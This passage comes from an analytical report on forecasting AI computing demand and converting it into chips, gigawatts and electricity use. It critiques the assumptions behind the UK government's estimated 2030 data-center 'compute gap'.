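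That estimate also depends on which models are counted. Including all open models, not just those with the best performance for their price, lowers it to 0.85, which means no progress. Prices can also fall for reasons that don't affect the FLOP count. A provider that serves more users in each batch can charge less per token, even though the model does just as many operations. The threefold annual gain may therefore overstate how quickly the number of operations falls.

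*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines one estimate based on inference prices with three based on training, and estimates that the operations needed for a given task fall 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. Over four years, that range would compound to a reduction of between fivefold and about 3,000-fold.

Some models, such as *GATE*, avoid the problem by counting "effective FLOPs", a measure that gives each operation more weight as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, one operation in 2030 would count as about 1,300 effective FLOPs of 2026. Comparing such a total with the number of operations chips can physically perform would suggest an enormous shortage that doesn't exist.

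### Cheaper AI and more use

Efficiency gains would quickly reduce demand if people kept doing the same things with AI. Ding thinks this happened briefly in the second quarter of 2025, when world demand fell by an estimated 21% from the previous quarter because American language models used fewer parameters per token. But people also use AI more when it gets cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect.

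*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of a given quality of output fell by about 70% a year. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, but the paper found that its token volume grew no faster than Google's.

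Lower prices probably caused only part of this growth. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI computation. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists estimates for rented cloud computers, which range from about 0.5 in one recent study to 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. Even at 1.2, a 70% price cut would increase use only about fourfold. Better models, the spread of agents, and developers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere probably also contributed.

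The elasticity determines whether efficiency raises or lowers the total. If an improvement reduces the operations per task by a factor of g, and the price falls by the same factor, total operations change by a factor of

g^(elasticity − 1).

With threefold gains each year for four years, g is 81. An elasticity of 0.5 would reduce total operations to a ninth of their level without the gains, while an elasticity of 1.2 would multiply them by 2.4. The two outcomes differ by a factor of 22, even though the users and technology are the same.

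People also use efficiency gains to get better results. Although achieving a given benchmark score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the extra computation goes into longer tasks. On OpenRouter, the average coding-agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. McKinsey expects companies developing AI to use up savings like DeepSeek's on more experiments and training.

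*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) shows how much the balance between the two effects matters. It projects demand for memory bandwidth, not operations, but the same reasoning applies. In its best case for the industry, use grows sixfold a year at first and still doubles in 2030, while efficiency improves 30% a year. Demand is then 20 times announced capacity by 2031. In its worst case, use grows 2.5-fold at first and soon slows to 1.2-fold or less, while efficiency improves 40% a year, and demand peaks in 2027. The efficiency assumptions are similar, so the outcomes differ mainly because of growth in use. Both efficiency assumptions are far below the 2.5-fold annual gain that Tadepalli estimates.

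### The same users, with very different totals

Forecasts multiply these quantities together, so moderate uncertainty about each can produce a very large range. In a forecast of AI's electricity use in 2030, *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (2026) uses a multiplier of 20 to 100 for inference and another of 5 to 20 for the wider AI ecosystem. Neither range is unusually wide, but together they produce estimates from 28 to 530 terawatt-hours.

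The table below does the same for the demand formula used earlier, with each row changing one assumption of the base case. In the base case, three billion people in 2030 each give AI ten tasks a day. Each task takes 100,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and methods are no more efficient than in 2026. That makes 3 × 10^15 tokens a day, about seven times the worldwide estimate for May 2026. The calculation covers only inference and excludes attention and caching.

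| Change from the base case | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| 1 billion users | 0.07 |
| 6 billion users | 0.44 |
| 10,000 tokens per task | 0.02 |
| 1 million tokens per task | 2.2 |
| 30 billion active parameters | 0.07 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 2.2 |
| Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for four years, same tasks | 0.006 |
| The same efficiency gain, with an elasticity of 0.5 | 0.035 |
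| The same efficiency gain, with an elasticity of 1.2 | 0.46 |

Combining the efficiency rows with the rows for smaller models or fewer tokens would count some savings twice, because smaller models and fewer tokens are two of the ways AI becomes more efficient.

The number of users matters least, since going from three billion to six billion only doubles the total. Three billion users would need 22 QFLOP, close to McKinsey's forecast, if each task used a million tokens and the model had a trillion active parameters. At 10,000 tokens per task and 30 billion active parameters, they would need only 0.007 QFLOP, which is less than Ding's estimate for 2025.

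## Converting operations into chips and electric power

Building data centers to meet a demand forecast in QFLOP per year requires first converting the forecast into chips and electric power. The arithmetic is simple, but published figures for how much computing one gigawatt supports differ more than tenfold, mainly because they assume different chips and number formats.

### From one QFLOP to terawatt-hours

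The conversion has five steps:

average FLOP/s = operations per year ÷ (3.16 × 10^7)

chips = average FLOP/s ÷ (peak rate × share of time running × utilization)

maximum IT load = chips × power per chip, including its share of servers and network

site power = maximum IT load × cooling overhead

electricity per year = site power × average share drawn × 8,766 hours

Nvidia's GB300, with a dense BF16 peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s, is a suitable current chip for the conversion. At SpaceX's Colossus 2 in August 2026, an IT load of 946 MW for 440,000 GB300s and GB200s works out to 2.15 kW per chip. The table assumes, as before, that chips run 80% of the time. It also assumes that cooling and other losses add 20% to the IT load, and that sites draw on average 70% of their maximum power, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range.

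| One QFLOP per year on GB300s | 40% utilization | 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Peak rate required | 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP/s |
| Chips | 40 million | 79 million |
| Maximum IT load | 85 GW | 170 GW |
| Site power, with cooling | 102 GW | 204 GW |
| Electricity per year | 630 TWh | 1,250 TWh |

Even the smaller amount of electricity is 2.5 times the 249 TWh that Great Britain consumed from its grid in 2024 (Shah 2026, *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*).

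Halving utilization doubles the number of chips and the power capacity they need, but electricity use may rise by less because a chip waiting for data can draw less than its maximum power. Utilization could also be higher than in either column. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) cites 40% to 70% for training frontier models. At 70%, one QFLOP would take 23 million chips and 49 GW of IT load. However, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B reached only 35% and 39%.

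### How much computing a gigawatt supports

A planner can calculate the power needed without counting chips by dividing the required peak rate by the FLOP/s that one gigawatt supports. The last column below shows the result for one QFLOP per year, again assuming that chips run 80% of the time at 40% utilization.

| Basis | Number format | Peak FLOP/s per GW | GW for one QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
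| AI 2027, for 2023 | 16-bit | 0.8 × 10^21 | 130 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | BF16 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 85 |
| Stargate Abilene, as planned | Not stated | 1.7 × 10^21 | 59 |
| AI 2027, projection for 2027 | 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^21 | 55 |
| UK annex, for 2030 | Not stated | 2.0 × 10^21 | 50 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | FP8, dense | 2.3 × 10^21 | 43 |
| van Berkel, from the rack figures | 8 to 16 bits | 4 × 10^21 | 25 |
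| Colossus 2, August 2026 | FP4, dense | 6.4 × 10^21 | 15 |
| van Berkel, as stated | 8 to 16 bits | 10 × 10^21 | 10 |

The Abilene row comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which puts the finished site at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s and 1.2 GW. The power figure probably includes cooling, while the Colossus 2 rows count only IT load, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

The two van Berkel rows should match. The paper, which compares data centers in orbit with data centers on Earth, describes a modern rack as delivering about half an exaFLOP/s for 120 kW. At that rate, 8,000 racks would deliver 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but the paper lists "about 10^22 FLOP/s" for a 1 GW facility with 8,000 of these racks. Van Berkel may have rounded to the nearest power of ten. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's main comparison, which treats one satellite as equivalent to one rack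 on Earth.

Supply estimates depend heavily on the assumed FLOP/s per gigawatt. For example, Elon Musk has proposed launching satellites with 100 GW of AI computing every year. Each year's launches would add 10 QFLOP per year at 10^22 FLOP/s per gigawatt, but only 1.2 QFLOP per year at Colossus 2's BF16 rate.

### Format, chip generation and overhead

The number format has the largest effect on the conversion. The chips at Colossus 2 have a peak rate 5.5 times higher in FP4 than in BF16 while drawing the same power. A forecaster who counts demand in BF16 but converts it with an FP4 rating will estimate less than a fifth of the power the work needs.

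The UK government's evidence annex uses two efficiency figures that differ even more. DSIT equates 6.1 GW with 12,000 exaFLOP/s, or about 2,000 gigaFLOP/s per watt. In a footnote about two British supercomputers, it uses 68.83 gigaFLOP/s per watt, which is 29 times lower. The lower figure probably comes from a supercomputer ranking, which measures 64-bit arithmetic. It is unsuitable for converting AI demand into power, because it would imply that one QFLOP per year needs over 1,400 GW.

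Newer chips usually do more operations per watt, but the gain also depends on the number format. Nvidia's latest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs, like the GB200 rack. Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 1,260 petaFLOP/s in FP8, 3.5 times the GB200 rack's rate, and SemiAnalysis gives the same ratio for dense FP8 and FP4. In BF16, however, Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives only 288 petaFLOP/s, 1.6 times the GB200 rack's rate. If the new rack draws more than 192 kW, 1.6 times the GB200 rack's 120 kW, it does fewer BF16 operations per watt than the older rack.

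Nvidia claims a much larger improvement, with its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack producing about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Higher peak rates can't explain all of that. Memory bandwidth also rises 2.7-fold, and the rest probably comes from shorter number formats, software and the choice of test. A planner who divided a gigawatt forecast by ten based on this claim would be assuming that all future work resembles Nvidia's test.

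New chips also take time to change the average. In August, Nvidia expected Vera Rubin systems to make up about 20% of its data-center revenue in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Most chips running in 2027 will therefore be older models, so a worldwide conversion should use the average of the installed stock.

Other equipment in the rack also uses power, so a data center needs more power per GPU than the GPU itself uses. A GB200 rack uses 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per GPU, and Colossus 2 needs 2.15 kW per GPU once the rest of the computing equipment is included. At 2.15 kW each, a gigawatt of IT load runs about 465,000 GPUs. DSIT estimates a million per gigawatt because it assumes that a GPU uses 1 kW and that all the power goes to GPUs.

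DSIT's assumption may also explain its conversion rate. Dividing 12,000 exaFLOP/s by 6.1 million GPUs gives 1.97 petaFLOP/s each, almost exactly the H100's dense FP8 rating. DSIT doesn't name the chip or the number format, so the figure could also be a rounded 16-bit rating for a newer chip.

The example adds 20% to the IT load for cooling, which may be too little for some sites. DSIT writes that cooling can take up to 40% of a data center's total energy. At that share, 85 GW of IT load would need 142 GW of site power instead of 102 GW.

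### Capacity is not consumption

Planners often describe a data center by its maximum rather than average power. A 2025 bill defines IT load as the "maximum electrical power available" to the computing equipment, according to *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) also notes that capacity usually means maximum power.

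British data show how far actual use can fall below that maximum. Shah matched electricity meters to 242 data centers and found that they consumed 4.5 TWh in 2024, an average of about 0.5 GW. DSIT puts the country's IT load that year at 1.8 GW. The metered figure excludes data centers that organizations run for themselves, so the two don't cover the same sites, but it includes cooling, which IT load does not. The grid operator used capacity to estimate consumption of 7.6 TWh for 2023, while the meters recorded 4.1 TWh.

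Forecasters also differ on how much of their connected capacity data centers will use. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, expects 5.2 GW of connected data centers in 2030 to consume just over 20 TWh a year, about 44% of what they would consume at full capacity. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, assumes 90% when calculating carbon emissions. At that rate, the same 5.2 GW would consume 41 TWh a year.

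AI sites probably run closer to their maximum than ordinary data centers do, because their chips are expensive to leave idle. But companies told NESO that demand takes an average of seven years to build up after a data center connects to the grid.

### A national plan in gigawatts

The UK annex shows how these choices affect policy. DSIT commissioned McKinsey to forecast demand and supply up to 2035, and McKinsey measured both in gigawatts of IT load.

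McKinsey used different methods for different parts of demand:

- **Businesses:** estimate how much firms in each industry will spend on generative AI, then divide by the operating cost per watt.
- **Consumers:** multiply interactions by the computing each needs, as in McKinsey's worldwide forecast.
- **Training:** project developers' training costs and divide by the operating cost per watt.
- **Other AI computing:** start from forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments.
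- **Traditional computing:** start from worldwide shipments of ordinary processors.

Only the consumer forecast starts from an amount of computing. The business forecast divides spending by an operating cost per watt. This avoids guessing model sizes and token counts, but the result depends on what counts as an operating cost. DSIT doesn't state the cost per watt in the demand model, but elsewhere in the annex it gives about £9.5 for London and £8.4 for Northern Virginia, apparently per year. Annual spending of £10 billion becomes 1.05 GW of demand at the London figure, or 1.19 GW at the Virginia figure.

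Van Berkel's estimate is far lower, at about $1 billion a year to operate a 1 GW site, or $1 per watt. It covers energy, staff, maintenance, taxes and land, but not the $35–60 billion needed to build the site. Spreading that construction cost over five years would add $7–12 billion a year, so DSIT's figure probably includes the cost of the hardware. Using Van Berkel's narrower definition with the same spending forecast would make estimated business demand about ten times higher.

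DSIT revised the annex in April 2026, but the demand, supply and gap figures stayed the same. DSIT's list of changes, *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), covers only emissions, water use and the environmental method. DSIT (2025) had estimated that AI computing would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. Gabbatiss pointed out in March that this implied less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, when the government's target for the grid in 2030 was 50 grams. The revised estimate is 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or an average of 3.4 to 12.3 million a year. Since the demand forecast had not changed, the increase came from later steps of the calculation.

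### What the 6.1 GW contains

The 6.1 GW of private-sector demand in McKinsey's medium scenario for 2030 includes traditional computing. Adding 0.2 GW of public-sector demand gives 6.3 GW, the annex's total for AI and traditional computing. DSIT gives traditional demand as 2.4 GW in 2035, with average growth of 6% a year, which implies about 1.8 GW in 2030. That leaves about 4.5 GW for AI, of which 4.3 GW is private.

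The conversion to exaFLOP/s shouldn't include traditional computing, which runs mostly on ordinary processors that do far fewer operations per watt than AI chips. The table first removes traditional computing, then applies the more realistic assumptions from above.

| Private-sector demand in 2030 | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|
| 6.1 GW at DSIT's conversion rate, full use | 0.38 |
| Only the 4.3 GW for AI | 0.27 |
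| Colossus 2's BF16 rate per gigawatt | 0.16 |
| Chips run 80% of the time at 40% utilization | 0.05 |

The 0.05 QFLOP figure is less than a seventh of the 0.38 QFLOP figure. It may be too low, because chips will improve by 2030, but comparing 0.38 QFLOP with a forecast of useful operations would greatly overstate the UK's share of world demand.

### A gap of 5 GW, 3 GW or 1 GW

DSIT's headline figure is a possible UK "compute gap" of up to 5 GW by 2030. The size of the gap depends mainly on which of McKinsey's three demand scenarios is paired with which of its three supply scenarios.

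The annex gives two different supply figures for 2030. In its discussion of the gap, supply reaches 3.3 GW, which DSIT calls the "base" case. Its year-by-year chart of the medium supply scenario shows a total of 5.3 GW, with 3.2 GW of AI capacity and 2.1 GW of other capacity.

| Demand in 2030 | Gap with 3.3 GW of supply | Gap with 5.3 GW of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | None (0.2 GW to spare) |
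| Medium, 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High, 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

The headline therefore combines the highest demand figure with the lower supply figure. McKinsey considers medium demand and base supply most likely, which gives a gap of 3 GW. The gap falls to 1 GW if the same demand is compared with the medium supply series.

The 3.3 GW probably belongs to the low supply scenario, despite the figure's name. Growth from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 3.3 GW in 2030 is about 11% a year, and five more years at that rate would bring supply to 5.5 GW, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW for 2035. Reaching the medium scenario's 8.5 GW by 2035 would require growth of 21% a year after 2030.

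One argument for using the lower figure is that DSIT describes the gap as what could happen "without intervention", while the medium supply scenario assumes that someone resolves the delays in connecting data centers to the grid. A forecast of what happens without government action shouldn't assume that those delays disappear. This argument justifies a gap of 3 GW, but the 5 GW headline figure also requires high demand.

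NESO's forecast of 5.2 GW for 2030 looks similar to the medium series, but it measures connected capacity, which normally has to cover cooling as well. If cooling and other losses add 20% to the power used by computing equipment, 5.2 GW leaves 4.3 GW for that equipment, and the gap with medium demand is 2 GW. NESO's full range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW leaves 3.1 to 5.3 GW, which covers both of DSIT's supply figures, so the forecast doesn't show which one is better.

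Planned projects are an even weaker guide. NESO counts 72.8 GW of connection requests up to 2039, many for projects that will probably never be built. Gabbatiss cites the energy regulator Ofgem's figure of about 20 GW for 71 projects whose developers have made a financial commitment. Some of these may also open after 2030 or take years to reach full power.

If UK demand exceeds supply, companies can run much of the work abroad. DSIT accepts that training can tolerate delays of more than 100 milliseconds. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, compared with the roughly 10 seconds a model takes to write a typical long answer. The case for domestic capacity is stronger for medical records, defence and other sensitive data. However, the demand figures exclude any large growth in frontier training in the UK, which would widen the gap between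 demand and supply.

Governments tend to drop these distinctions when they turn a forecast into policy. In November 2026, Clark and colleagues still cited the government's estimate of around 6 GW of data-center capacity by 2030, compared with about 2 GW today. That total is close to McKinsey's medium forecast for all computing, and AI would need about 4.5 GW of it.

### When to plan in gigawatts and when in FLOPs

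Gigawatts are the right unit for deciding where to put data centers and how to supply them with power. Grid operators have to plan connections years in advance, often before anyone knows which chips a site will contain, and cables and cooling systems have to handle the maximum load whatever computation the chips perform. To estimate fuel use or emissions, planners need terawatt-hours, and should state what share of the maximum load they expect sites to draw.

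FLOPs are a better unit than gigawatts for deciding how much computing to provide. The UK government wants to expand public computing for researchers 20-fold, starting from two supercomputers that use less than 0.01 GW. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology converts this goal into 0.2 GW of power. If the new chips do 1.5 times as many operations per watt in the format researchers need, 0.2 GW would provide a 30-fold increase, and 0.13 GW would be enough for the 20-fold goal.

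For a forecast several years ahead, it makes sense to count operations first and convert them to gigawatts last, stating the chip, number format, utilization and overhead so that others can redo the conversion when the hardware changes. For example, a gap of 3 GW corresponds to about 0.035 QFLOP per year in BF16 on Colossus 2's chips. If chips in 2030 do twice as many BF16 operations per watt at the same utilization, the same work will need 1.5 GW.
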